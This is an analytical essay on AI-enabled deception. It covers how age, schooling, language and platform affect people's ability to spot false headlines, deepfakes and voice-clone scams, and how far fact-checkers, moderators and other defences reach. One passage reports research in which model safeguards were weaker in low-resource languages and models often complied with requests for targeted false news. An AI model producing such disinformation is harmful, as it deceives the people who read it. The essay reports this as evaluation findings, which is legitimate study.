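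A developer that cites social defences as a reason for cheaper security saves money, while schools, banks and governments pay for the defences. Google DeepMind's examples of safeguards include monitoring, user verification and rewards for finding flaws, but none of these would teach or equip an audience. Bernardi and colleagues ask governments, philanthropists and private organisations to fund adaptation, but do not assign developers a fixed share.

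Improving people's ability to check need not cost much. Amar and colleagues put the full cost of their programme at $4.84 per student, or less than $1 if existing teachers taught it and someone else paid to develop the curriculum. At the full cost, teaching ten million students would cost about $48 million. By comparison, UNESCO's literacy programmes had nearly $5 million for 59 countries in 2022 and 2023, or about $85,000 per country. A regulator could let a developer count social defences in its favour only if the developer has measured them or helped pay for them.

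### What would show that waiting works

No trial has yet compared the speed of adaptation with the speed of AI progress. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring a society's resilience by defining the outcome of interest and then identifying the capacities that may influence it. Such a measure could show developers where to expect weak defences. Researchers would still have to test whether people in places with good scores are harder to deceive, and whether a programme can improve a bad score in time.

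Researchers could run a trial in a region with weak defences, randomly assigning villages to a training programme, a bank delay on suspicious transfers, both or neither. Over the following year, they would make unannounced test calls to people who had agreed to them, using the newest voice models for some simulated scams and human callers for others. They would count how many people tried to pay and how many rejected genuine calls.

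Suppose the threshold is again a rise of 3 percentage points in the probability of being deceived, and the newest model causes a rise of 10 points in villages without the programme. If the rise in villages with it stayed below 3 points all year, and people there rejected no more genuine calls than before, a developer could reasonably delay releasing its model until the programme had covered the region. If the protection worked only against voices generated by last year's models, or faded before anyone could repeat the lessons, waiting would just postpone the harm. Even a successful programme would come too late if it took three years to cover the region and an equally good open-weights model came out after one.

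## How much literacy, education and age change people's ability to check

Testing groups separately, or training one of them before a release, is worthwhile only if groups differ a good deal in how well they check. Age and schooling are the obvious traits to consider, because both are easy to record and the law already treats age as a possible vulnerability. In tests with news headlines, though, schooling makes very little difference, and older people do better than younger ones. Fraud losses follow a different age pattern, and some checking skills don't help anyone against good fakes.

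### Discernment and wariness

Suppose researchers show the same headlines to two groups. A trusting group believes 80% of the true headlines and 40% of the false ones. A wary group believes 50% of the true headlines and 15% of the false ones. The wary group believes fewer false headlines but also rejects half of the true ones, so counting only the false headlines each group believes would make the wary group look much better at judging headlines than it is.

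Psychologists separate the two things with signal detection theory. They assume that every headline gives a reader some impression of truth, that true headlines give a stronger impression on average, and that the reader believes whatever exceeds a personal cutoff. Discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that true and false headlines make, in standard deviations:

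**d′ = z(share of true items believed) − z(share of false items believed)**

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 40% becomes −0.25. The trusting group's d′ is therefore 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.09. For the wary group, 15% becomes −1.04, so its d′ is about 1.04. The wary group believes far fewer falsehoods because it has a stricter cutoff, but it is no better at telling them from the truth.

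Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0, however trusting or suspicious they are. With a d′ of 1.09 and no bias toward calling headlines true or false, a person would judge about 71% of them correctly.

### Schooling, age and habits of thought

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for the United States. It pools the raw data from 31 experiments in which 11,561 adults made 256,337 judgements about news headlines. Participants were right 68% of the time and were almost equally accurate on true and false headlines. Their average d′, a measure of how well people distinguish true headlines from false ones, was 1.19.

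The table gives several of the differences Sultan and colleagues estimated. The last column converts each difference into the share of headlines a reader with no leaning would judge correctly, using the average d′ as the midpoint.

| Comparison | Difference in d′ | Approximate share correct |
|---|---|---|
| More education (two standard deviations) | +0.07 | 72% to 73% |
| 31 years older (two standard deviations) | +0.38 | 69% to 75% |
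| Democrat instead of Republican | +0.42 | 69% to 76% |
| Headline shown with its source | +0.44 | 69% to 76% |
| Recruited through MTurk instead of Lucid | +0.60 | 67% to 77% |
| More analytical thinking (two standard deviations) | +0.66 | 67% to 78% |

Education had little or no effect on how well people told true headlines from false ones. More educated people were slightly more inclined to believe headlines, whether true or false. Older people were better at telling them apart and more suspicious of headlines in general, so they did especially well on false ones.

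Analytical thinking made the largest difference. The experiments measured it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. It isn't clear what the test measures. High scorers may try harder, know more, or distrust their first answer.

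In the table, printing the source beside a headline helped readers slightly more than 31 extra years of age did, which suggests that the information people are shown can matter as much as their traits. The gap between participants recruited through MTurk and those recruited through Lucid, two services researchers use to find paid participants, is also larger than the gap between young and old. A developer who tested pensioners from one service and students from the other could easily mistake a difference between the services for an effect of age.

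In the six experiments that asked whether people had seen a headline before, familiarity had no clear effect on discernment but a very large one on the cutoff for believing a headline (a shift of 1.03). For a reader of average discernment, that shift could raise the share of false headlines believed from about 13% to 47%, and the share of true ones from 53% to 87%. Part of the effect may be that people report a headline as familiar because they find it plausible. But to the extent that repetition causes belief, a propagandist can make people of any age or schooling more likely to believe a claim by repeating it.

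These results have little to do with literacy in the ordinary sense, because every participant could read English headlines on a screen. The lowest of the three education levels combined people who had finished secondary school with people who hadn't, so someone who left school at eleven would count the same as someone who finished but didn't go to university. The finding that education matters little among people who read well is no evidence about people who read badly. To include them, researchers have to read the items aloud, as interviewers did in the Uttar Pradesh trial of literacy tips.

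Sultan and colleagues also warn that older people who join online studies probably have better digital skills than others their age. If so, the true age effect is smaller than +0.38 and might even be negative among people who rarely go online.

### Whether the pattern holds outside the United States

*Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (Arechar, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar experiment on a much wider population. Social media users in 16 countries saw true and false headlines about COVID-19, drawn from the same set everywhere, and 8,527 of them rated the headlines' accuracy. The researchers measured discernment as the average rating of true headlines minus that of false ones, so their results can't be compared with d′.

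The effects ranked in much the same order. Each standard deviation on the Cognitive Reflection Test was associated with 3.4 percentage points more discernment, and the relationship was positive in every country. Having a college degree was associated with 1.6 points per standard deviation. If half the sample had a degree, graduates and non-graduates would be about two standard deviations apart on this measure, so graduates would score roughly 3 points higher. Caring about accuracy when sharing had a larger effect, at 4.9 points per standard deviation. General trust in others made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that people fall for misinformation just because they are gullible.

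Younger people again discerned less well, as did people in less urban areas, members of ethnic minorities and, more surprisingly, people who placed themselves high on the social ladder. A developer who assumed that poor people are the worst at checking would have been wrong in this experiment.

The gaps between countries were larger. Participants in India believed false headlines more than twice as much as participants in the United Kingdom, while belief in true headlines varied comparatively little. An average across the experiment's countries would therefore describe neither India nor the United Kingdom well. The samples were not representative, and some were better educated than their country's population, so the gaps between whole populations could be larger or smaller.

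The relationship between age and susceptibility to misinformation varies by country. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world*, from 2020, compared five countries. Each standard deviation of age was associated with a fall in susceptibility of 0.31 points in Ireland and 0.12 in the United States, but a rise of 0.12 in Mexico. Education made almost no difference in any of the five. The outcome was susceptibility alone, so older Irish people may have been better at telling true claims from false ones or just more suspicious of all claims. Either way, a developer can't assume that an age effect found in Ireland holds in Mexico.

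### Why older people share more false news

Older people share more false headlines than younger people, which is odd if they are good at recognising them. In *Less than you think*, Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019) linked a survey to the Facebook posts of 1,191 Americans who agreed to hand over their data after the 2016 election, and counted links to websites on a list of fake news publishers. More than 90% had shared none. People over 65 had shared an average of 0.75 articles each from these sites, compared with 0.26 in the next-oldest group.

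Some of that could reflect politics, since most fake news that year favoured Donald Trump and conservatives shared more of it. But after the researchers adjusted for ideology, education and the total number of links each person posted, people over 65 still shared nearly seven times as many fake articles as the youngest group. That estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error compatible with anything from about 1.5 to 29 times. Using a different list of publishers, the estimate was just over three times, with a range of about 1.7 to 6. The finding that older people shared more is therefore fairly secure, but the famous figure of seven times is not. Education had no clear effect on sharing.

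Several things could reconcile this with the headline tests:

- **Sharing is a different act from judging.** In every one of the 16 countries, Arechar and colleagues found that people were less discerning when asked what they would share than when asked what was accurate. Many would share headlines that they could have recognised as false if someone had asked.
- **Older people may see more false news.** In an experiment, everybody sees the same number of false headlines. On Facebook, people see what their friends and the company's software put in front of them, and Guess, Nagler and Tucker had no record of that.
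- **The people differ.** A 75-year-old who completes online surveys for money may be better at this than a 75-year-old who uses Facebook to keep up with grandchildren.
- **A few people can drive an average.** Only 13 of the 1,191 participants shared five or more fake articles. The average for people over 65 says little about the typical pensioner, who probably shared nothing.

The gap between judging and sharing explains how both results can be true, but not why the gap should widen with age. Greater exposure would explain that, and is probably a large part of the answer. In the risk sum, older people would then have a higher *n*, the number of people a deception reaches, without being easier to deceive. They would also raise *n* for their friends whenever they passed a story on. Training them to recognise false headlines would do little to reduce either their exposure or their sharing.

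### Losing money often and losing a lot

Unlike headline tests, which measure belief, fraud records measure how much money people lose. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) publishes the most complete breakdown by age. The table uses 2025 figures from IC3 (2026), except for the total for people over 60, which comes from a cybersecurity blog, Security Point Break (2026), and is slightly more exact. The last column divides losses by complaints.

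| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $2.96 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.75 billion | $38,500 |

People over 60 made the most complaints, but there are nearly twice as many of them as Americans in their twenties, so the two groups complained at roughly the same rate per person. The loss per complaint was almost eight times as high in the older group. Some of these crimes, such as extortion, don't depend on deceiving anyone.

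The Federal Trade Commission, which collects a broader set of reports, found in its report to Congress on 2024 (FTC, 2025) that people over 60 reported losing money at lower rates than younger adults. They were much more likely to report a fraud that had cost them nothing, but when they did lose money, they lost more. According to AARP, an American association for older people, the median loss was about $417 for people in their twenties, $1,000 for people in their seventies and over $1,600 for people above 80.

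The contrast is greatest between the youngest and oldest age groups in Shimpi's *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often*, which charts the FTC's 2025 data for Illinois. Of the people aged 19 or under who filed fraud reports, 41.5% had lost money, with a median loss of $129. Of those aged 80 or over, 16.0% had lost money, with a median loss of $1,500. A threshold might therefore single out teenagers if it were based on the number of victims, but people aged 80 or over if it were based on the amount lost.

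Those percentages are shares of the people who filed a report, so they don't measure the chance of being fooled. An 82-year-old who recognises a scam may well report it as a public duty, while a teenager may just delete the message. A group that reports the scams it avoids will seem harder to deceive than it is. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, so even small differences in who complains could reverse the ranking.

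The effect of age also depends on the kind of scam. In 2024, people over 60 were five times as likely as younger people to report losing money to fake technical support, in which a caller or a pop-up warning offers to fix a computer problem that doesn't exist. Older people may therefore be the group most exposed to one misuse of a model but not to another.

Losses among older people are also very uneven. According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), which summarises the FTC's latest report, 6% of older victims lost $100,000 or more, and they accounted for 70% of the money. That averages about $310,000 each for these 6,769 people and about $8,500 each for the rest. Rijo (2026) reports in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* that investment scams alone took $1.06 billion from older people, 42%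 more than the year before. If a few thousand people lose most of the money, testing typical members of an age group will miss most of the harm.

Much of the age difference in losses must come from wealth. Novak (2026) points out in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* that Americans aged 62 to 80 hold about 51% of the country's wealth and millennials about 11%. Even if fraudsters deceived people of every age equally often, they would take more from the old. Dollars are also an imperfect measure of harm. A student who loses $417 may have lost her rent, but she has forty years to earn it back, while a retired man who loses his savings has no working years left to replace them.

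The true totals are very uncertain. The FTC estimates that older people lost between about $13 billion and $119.5 billion to fraud in 2025, depending on its assumptions about unreported cases. None of these figures show how much AI added to the losses.

Even so, the average loss per complaint varied almost eightfold with age, while in the headline tests a 31-year difference in age changed the share of headlines people misjudged only from about 31% to 25%. On present evidence, developers can learn more about where deception does the most damage from what people stand to lose than from how well they judge headlines.

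### When nobody can tell by looking

Fake pictures, voices and videos are harder to judge than headlines. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers on how well people recognise them. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with a confidence interval of 48.9% to 62.1%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. For someone no more inclined to answer "real" than "fake", 55.5% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.28, less than a quarter of the average d′ for headlines.

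The fakes in earlier experiments came from older software, but results with newer voices are no more encouraging. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners judged a cloned voice and the original to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. The voices belonged to strangers, and a father may do better with his daughter's. But the listeners were calm and knew that some of the voices were fake, which may have helped them.

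Professional experience helps less than one might hope, as the mistakes of Kamali and colleagues' intelligence analysts before their lesson showed.

As fakes improve, everyone's ability to tell them from genuine recordings (d′) falls towards 0, so the gaps between groups must shrink too. At 0, a retired judge and a teenager are both guessing and do equally well. Groups could still differ in how many fakes they believe, but only because some have a stricter cutoff for believing any recording, and those groups would reject genuine recordings as often as they reject fakes.

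Even when nobody can detect synthetic media by looking or listening, the audience still matters, because some people can check in other ways. A father who hears a fake of his daughter's voice can ring her back, unless she is at sea and can't be reached. As fakes improve, access to another source therefore becomes a better guide to who is at risk, and skill with images and voices becomes a worse one. Better fakes remove protection from people who used to rely on a good ear, and those people can't be identified by age or schooling.

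### Checking by other means

Checking a message works only if the source used to check it is independent of the sender. The FTC describes an older person who received an email in May 2024, supposedly from the FTC, about misuse of a Social Security number. The victim tried to contact the agency but called the number in the email, and the person who answered told them to wire $75,000. A survey that asked people whether they check suspicious messages could have counted this victim as someone who does.

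Searching the web has a similar weakness. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles, with some encouraged to search online first. Across the experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false articles, by about 19% in one of them.

The researchers recorded some participants' search results and found that the effect was concentrated among people who got low-quality results. Soon after a false story appears, reliable outlets may have published nothing about it, while unreliable ones repeat it. Someone who pastes the headline into a search engine then finds several sites that agree with it, so their own search exposes them to the repetition that causes the familiarity effect.

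So encouraging people to "do their own research" can make matters worse where good sources are scarce, but that isn't a reason to give up on checking. The experiments tested web searches about news, which can return whatever someone spreading a falsehood has put online. That person can't plant false information in the same way in a call to a number the father has had for years. Researchers who measure capacity to verify should therefore record which method people use and what they find, because whether someone checked predicts very little by itself.

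Two people who are equally good at spotting fraud can lose very different amounts if only one lives in a country with a service that can freeze the transferred money, or knows that it exists. The person who wired $75,000 soon realised the mistake and told the FTC, which passed the report to the FBI, and the FBI got the receiving bank to freeze the full amount. In 2024, the FBI and its partner banks froze $469 million of the $651.5 million at stake in 2,651 such cases, or 72%. These cases reached the FBI in time for it to attempt a freeze, so the share for all fraud must be far lower.

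### Asking people how well they check

People are poor judges of their own digital literacy, so asking them to rate it is an unreliable way for a developer to sort audiences by skill, even though questionnaires are cheap and most people will happily answer. Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021), in *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, tested Americans' judgment of news headlines and asked them how they compared with everyone else. Three in four overestimated themselves, and on average respondents placed themselves 22 percentiles too high.

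In the 16-country experiment, too, large majorities in every country told Arechar and colleagues that accuracy was very or extremely important to them when deciding what to share. Yet participants in every country distinguished true from false less well when choosing what to share than when rating accuracy. They also rated a set of literacy tips as more helpful than a simple reminder to think about accuracy, although the reminder worked about twice as well.

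Self-reports can still be informative. In the same experiment, people who said they liked to think things through were better at discernment, by 3.7 points per standard deviation, about as much as the Cognitive Reflection Test predicted. People may know their own habits better than their own skill. But basing a threshold on self-reports is risky, because an overconfident group will report that it needs no protection, and a developer who believes it will relax the safeguards for people who are easy to deceive.

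### A study that could move a threshold

Setting a threshold requires knowing how much a particular model adds to the chance of deceiving each group, which none of the work above measures. Researchers could measure this by making test calls like those in the village trial proposed in the previous section, with and without the model's help. They would have to choose the groups in advance, sort people by a short reading test instead of by schooling, and recruit older people by telephone or through clinics as well as online. They would count attempted payments and rejected genuine calls, and record who checked through a channel that the caller didn't control. They would also record whether each person had anyone to call, because that may well predict the result better than age.

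Differences between groups would matter only if they were fairly large. Suppose a developer's limit is 3 percentage points of added risk, and the model adds 2 points for most people but 8 points for the tenth of the population with the weakest reading skills. The average is 2.6 points, so the model passes a rule based on the average but fails one based on the most exposed group. If it added 3 points for the weakest readers instead, the average would be 2.1 and the two rules would give nearly the same result.

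A study of practical size could also detect a gap of the first kind, which is large enough to change a decision about release. If one person in ten falls for the scam without the model's help, researchers would need about 950 people in each of four groups (poor and good readers, with and without the model), or about 3,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of finding the gap at the usual level of significance. Detecting a gap of one percentage point would take roughly 125,000 people, but researchers can ignore gaps that small because they would not change the decision.

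## How much language and platform change people's ability to check

Suppose a Polish nurse working in Dublin hears a rumour that her hospital is closing its emergency department. She searches in English and finds a correction within a minute. Her mother, who lives with her and reads only Polish, hears the same rumour and searches in Polish. The mother may be the more careful reader, but she finds nothing because nobody has written a correction in Polish.

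Schooling and age make fairly small differences to how well people judge headlines, as the previous section described. The means of checking vary much more by language and platform. Some languages have dozens of fact-checking sites and others have none. People can read the replies to a false public post, but on a phone call they hear only the caller. How many more people believe falsehoods as a result is much less certain.

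### Fact-checkers

*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 70 languages for the Reporters' Lab at Duke University. At least 64 of the 134 languages confirmed for GPT-5.4 have no fact-checker in the census. This comparison is more useful than one with all of the world's more than 7,000 languages, which exaggerates the gap because most people speak one of the larger languages.

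Some very widely spoken languages also have few fact-checking sites for their size. In *Fact-checkers extend their global reach with 391 outlets, but growth has slowed* (2022), Duke Reporters' Lab counted at least 166 sites publishing in English, 55 in Spanish, 36 in French, 14 in Arabic, 13 in Korean and 11 in Hindi. Korean has roughly 80 million speakers, or one site for every 6 million, while Hindi has about 600 million, or one for every 55 million. Indians who read English can use the English sites too, but most Indians don't read English.

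Funding for fact-checking is shrinking. Of the 141 organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), 38.3% cut staff in 2025, and about three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. Meta's fact-checking programme supplied 34.3% of their revenue on average, down from 45.5% the year before. Meta has formally ended the programme only in the United States. A complete withdrawal would do much more damage, because nearly 160 projects, about a third of the world total, belonged to the programme in early 2025, according to Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025).

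The evidence doesn't show that small languages suffered most from these cuts. More than 30 projects stopped in 2025 and only 10 started, but Ryan found the losses spread fairly evenly across continents, and new projects opened in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan. The share of surveyed organisations that publish in more than one language rose from 52.5% to 60.6%, though closures could explain part of that rise, because organisations that close drop out of the survey. Neither count tracks closures by language, so a language could lose its only fact-checker without changing the regional totals much.

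### Moderators

Platform moderators remove false posts or limit their spread. This lowers *n* in the risk sum, but it doesn't help people who still see those posts check them.

In a Dublin City University report, *Understanding and Countering Dis/Misinformation from a Multilingual and Minority Language Perspective*, Erdocia and Walsh (2026) argue that the same languages lack moderators, fact-checkers and detection tools. They call this a "protection gap" and illustrate it with two figures from a series of webinars, both of which need correcting.

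The first is that a major video platform reportedly employs over 15,000 English-language moderators, fewer than ten for some official EU languages and none for Irish. They don't name the platform. If it is YouTube, the number is out of date. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) gives these figures for YouTube reviewers at the end of June 2025:

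| Language of the videos | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| English | 3,198 |
| Spanish | 525 |
| French | 250 |
| Estonian | 38 |
| Slovak | 6 |
| Irish | 3 |
| Maltese | 0 |
| No language needed, or language unknown | 6,908 |

Until August 2024, YouTube counted the people in the last row as English reviewers, which may explain the larger figure. The English row still includes some engineers and product managers. YouTube counts anyone who reviewed ten Irish videos in six months as an Irish reviewer, and Google says reviewers sometimes use translation tools, so YouTube may have fewer than three reviewers who are fluent in Irish.

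The second figure comes from the Facebook Papers, a set of leaked internal documents. As first reported in 2021, about 87% of Facebook's budget for classifying misinformation went to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world. The 87% has also been described as the share for English content, but it leaves out English posts in Nigeria and includes Spanish posts in Texas, so it shows a gap between countries more than between languages.

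Platforms can also describe their language coverage in flattering ways. TikTok said it could moderate at least one official language of every EU country. Euronews (2024) reported that the company had no moderators dedicated to Irish or Maltese. Both statements can be true, because English is an official language in Ireland and Malta.

Small languages also have fewer posts to review, so raw moderator counts make the gap look larger than it is. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* therefore compares the number of moderators with the volume of content in each language. For the same volume of content on X, Portuguese has 9% as many moderators as English, and Arabic and Spanish have 7% each, The Media Leader reported. X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. Relative to content, YouTube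 assigns more moderators to most of the languages it covers than to English. A Spanish speaker's protection therefore depends heavily on which site she uses, even though Spanish is a major language.

*Trading nuance for scale?* analysed 439 million moderation decisions by eight large platforms and found that software made the vast majority of them, so even a perfect count of human moderators would leave out most moderation. The EU database that holds these decisions has no data on language, so outsiders can't use it to see whether the software makes more mistakes in Slovak than in German. Since February 2026, the European Commission has had platforms' transparency reports in a standard format, which makes them easier to compare. Erdocia and Walsh want those reports to show moderation results for each language, as well as staffing.

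More staff and more data might not be enough to moderate some languages well. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, English-speaking reviewers who read Mandarin posts in translation judged their harmfulness differently from native speakers. *Think Outside the Data (2025)* argues that moderation software built around English would still handle some languages badly even with more training text, because it copes poorly with complex word forms and sentences that mix languages. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, using interviews and a survey of 562 frequent social media users. It classes all four as low-resource, although Tamil and Kiswahili each have tens of millions of speakers.

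### Detectors and model safeguards

Software that recognises AI-written text also works less well in some languages. Erdocia and Walsh cite a benchmark, MULTITuDE, on which detectors' performance dropped sharply across languages, although detectors trained on several languages have since become competitive. They also describe a cheaper approach for languages with almost no training data. When researchers gave language models word or sentence translations into a larger language, the models classified texts in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, with usable accuracy. The method could probably extend to spotting falsehoods, though that wasn't the task here.

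Most people never use a detector themselves, so a weak one hurts them indirectly, by slowing down fact-checkers and moderators. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 36.5% of organisations named poor support for languages other than English as a problem with AI tools. Over half of the organisations use AI for translation, which may let a small team cover a second language.

Erdocia and Walsh also cite research from 2023 in which GPT-4's safeguards were weaker in some low-resource languages than in English, though the size of the gap may have changed since. They also report a newer evaluation in which researchers asked eight models more than 66,000 times for false news articles aimed at particular readers, in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. Even the model that complied least often did so in nearly half of cases. All four languages have well over 100 million speakers,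 so the evaluation provides little evidence about smaller languages such as Irish or Quechua.

Erdocia and Walsh describe one way to handle this uncertainty. Ecuador's court guidelines suspend AI use in cases involving speakers of Kichwa or Shuar until a model proves as reliable in those languages as in Spanish. Like the extra factor of ten for children in American pesticide law, the guidelines require more protection when data are missing. A developer could apply the same principle to deception tests by not assuming that a good result in English holds in a language it hasn't tested.

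### Where the message arrives

A person's options also depend on how a message reaches them. The table compares three common ways.

| What the recipient can do | Public feed | Encrypted group chat | Phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| See other people's objections | yes, in the replies | only from group members | no |
| See a label or correction | if the platform adds one | rarely | no, at most a warning about the number |
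| Search for the claim | yes | yes, though a voice note is hard to search | usually after hanging up |
| Send it to a fact-checker | yes | yes, by forwarding it | only with a recording or notes |
| Take time to decide | yes | usually | only by resisting the caller |

The phone call is worst on every row, and it is also where the cloned-voice fraud takes place. The group chat comes in between. Its operator can't read the messages, so it can't tell which are false. WhatsApp marks messages that people have forwarded many times, but the mark doesn't show whether they are true. People in a group also know each other, so a false message can come from a cousin, and anyone who objects has to contradict the cousin in front of the family.

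Erdocia and Walsh recount that AI-generated fakes of political leaders reached millions of voters in India's 2024 election through hundreds of WhatsApp groups in several languages. No one knows how many of those voters believed the fakes, or doubted them but had no way to check.

### Labels and provenance marks

A label identifies a picture or video as AI-generated. A provenance mark is information attached to a file about how it was made, which apps that can read it can display. Copying, screenshots and some messaging services remove that information, so a video can have its mark on the platform where it was first posted but lose it by the time a copy reaches a family chat.

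If a platform labels many fakes, users may also start to treat unlabelled videos as genuine, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Uneven language coverage could make this worse. Suppose one video in ten is fake in each language, and a platform labels 80% of fakes in English but only 20% in Tamil, and never labels a real video. Of 1,000 English videos, 920 have no label and 20 of those are fake, or about 2%. Of 1,000 Tamil videos, 980 have no label and 80 of those are fake, or about 8%. Someone who learned from English videos to trust unlabelled ones would be wrong almost four times as often with Tamil videos.

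People can be warned about false content before they see it, without anyone having to detect a particular fake. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, a review found that brief explanations and reminders about accuracy made misinformation less credible by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. As with literacy training, those figures alone don't show whether people also came to doubt true content. But a bank or telephone company can send such warnings by text message or radio, in any language it is willing to translate them into, and reach people before a fraudster calls.

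### Community notes and tip lines

On X, volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts. A note becomes visible only after people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. This rule keeps out many partisan notes, but it requires enough raters who read the language and hold different views. In a language with a few dozen active raters, even a good note might never appear.

Note writers also need sources to cite. Erdocia and Walsh describe a study by the Spanish fact-checker Maldita, which found that The Journal, a small Irish news site, was at times among the fact-checkers cited most often in notes worldwide. They take this as a sign that speakers of other languages are underserved, though it may only reflect that people write most notes in English. Either way, a correction in English doesn't help the nurse's mother.

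Notes can also come too late. If 80% of a post's readers see it on the first day and the note appears on the second, at most 20% can see the note before they read the post. The first 80% may never see the post again. A note is more useful against a false claim that circulates for weeks than against one that matters for only a day, such as a rumour on election morning that a polling station has closed.

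A tip line is a number to which people can forward a suspicious message and get an answer from a fact-checker. It suits group chats because it doesn't require anyone to monitor private messages. If fact-checkers have already dealt with the claim, software can send back the existing article in seconds, while a new claim may take days. But people have to suspect a message and know the number before they can use a tip line, so those who are easily taken in will seldom use one. The service also needs fact-checkers who understand the message, so languages with few fact-checkers will be poorly served unless someone pays for more.

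Community organisations can also sometimes bring corrections to people who didn't ask for them. The Journal translated explanatory articles into Polish and gave them to Saturday schools in Ireland, where teenagers took them home to their parents. Erdocia and Walsh say the project worked but ended because it had no continuing funding. They give no measure of whether the parents became harder to deceive.

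### Asking a chatbot

People can now also ask a chatbot whether a claim is true. On X, users can ask Grok, the platform's own chatbot, in a reply under the post, and everyone who reads the thread can see the answer. For someone whose language has no fact-checkers, a chatbot may be the only service that answers. It can also draw on reports in a larger language and answer in the user's own, which gives it an advantage over searching in a small language. Erdocia and Walsh cite research in which checking claims against reporting in other languages improved automatic detection of fake news. In the nurse's family, the mother could ask in Polish and get an answer based on the English correction.

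In a literature review that Erdocia and Walsh describe, a clear majority of studies of under-resourced languages reported substantially worse output from language models. The models invented more details about local names and places and were worse at detecting disinformation. This is a serious weakness in a fact-checker, since many rumours involve local names and places. The answer can also depend on the language of the question, as the Persian exam questions showed.

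A chatbot may also depend on the source it is supposed to check. The pro-Russian Pravda network publishes similar content in dozens of languages, including on an Irish news site that fact-checkers found through informal contacts, since nobody monitors Irish-language content systematically. A chatbot that searches for Irish pages about a news event will find few, so one such site could make up a large part of its evidence. Erdocia and Walsh raise a similar worry about training data. For a chatbot to count as an independent check, its developer would need to make it search in several languages and show the user where each claim came from.

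Fact-checkers, notes and chatbots can check public claims, such as whether a hospital is closing, but not whether a particular woman is under arrest. To find that out, the father would have to reach someone who knows where she is, perhaps the company that operates her ship. Most of the evidence on the language gap concerns posts and articles, not banks' fraud lines, so it applies much more to propaganda, health rumours and widely copied scams than to a call made to one person. The number of fact-checkers in a language is therefore a poor guide for a developer estimating the risk of voice fraud, because the people called would need to check with other institutions, such as a bank or an employer.

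### Students in Lebanon

Lebanese students, who can often read Arabic and either French or English, have more sources to check than most speakers of a small language. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Keyrouz, 2026) surveyed 36 of them and interviewed four. All 36 said that in the previous three months they had seen content they suspected was false, manipulated or made with AI. When asked how they usually respond, 64% chose ignoring it and 17% chose reporting it. Some could describe ways to check a post, but in the interviews students were unsure what to trust and whether reporting would change anything.

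The survey is small, and Keyrouz warns that it doesn't represent Lebanese students. Even if the 36 respondents had been a random sample, the share of Lebanese students who usually ignore suspicious content could be anywhere from about 48% to 78%. Nobody checked whether the suspicious content was false, so the survey measures suspicion but not how well respondents can tell true content from false.

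Still, the answers suggest why skill at spotting fakes may not protect people. Reporting a post is worthwhile only if someone who understands it will read the report. If X gives Arabic 7% of the moderators that English gets for the same amount of content, a student may be right to doubt that her report will matter, and more lessons in spotting fakes wouldn't change that. Keyrouz therefore recommends human review where language or local context matters and better feedback to people who report posts, along with practical teaching.

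### From fewer resources to more deception

Researchers have documented that many languages have fewer moderators, fact-checkers and tools, but the claim that more people believe falsehoods as a result is an inference. Erdocia and Walsh write, plausibly, that false content "can circulate longest" in the languages with the least protection, but they also say that nobody can currently quantify the volume or influence of disinformation in Irish. They give the example of Santali speakers in India, who lacked reliable health information online during the pandemic, but this doesn't show what those speakers came to believe.

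The search experiments in the previous section come closest to linking the two, because they suggest that people who try to check a story can be misled when reliable reports are scarce. But the participants were Americans, and the shortage of reliable reports on a new story is usually temporary. In a language with no fact-checkers, reliable outlets may never catch up. That could make the effect larger, but people may also have learned not to trust a search at all.

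The inference could also be wrong for a particular language. Almost all Irish speakers know English, so they can check claims in English, and Erdocia and Walsh find that disinformation is more often about Irish than in it. Propagandists may ignore languages with few speakers, although cheap translation gives them less reason to. Machine-translated scams in Irish are still visibly unnatural, which gives careful readers a clue that English readers no longer have. More moderation isn't always better, since software that handles a language badly also removes true posts, including corrections.

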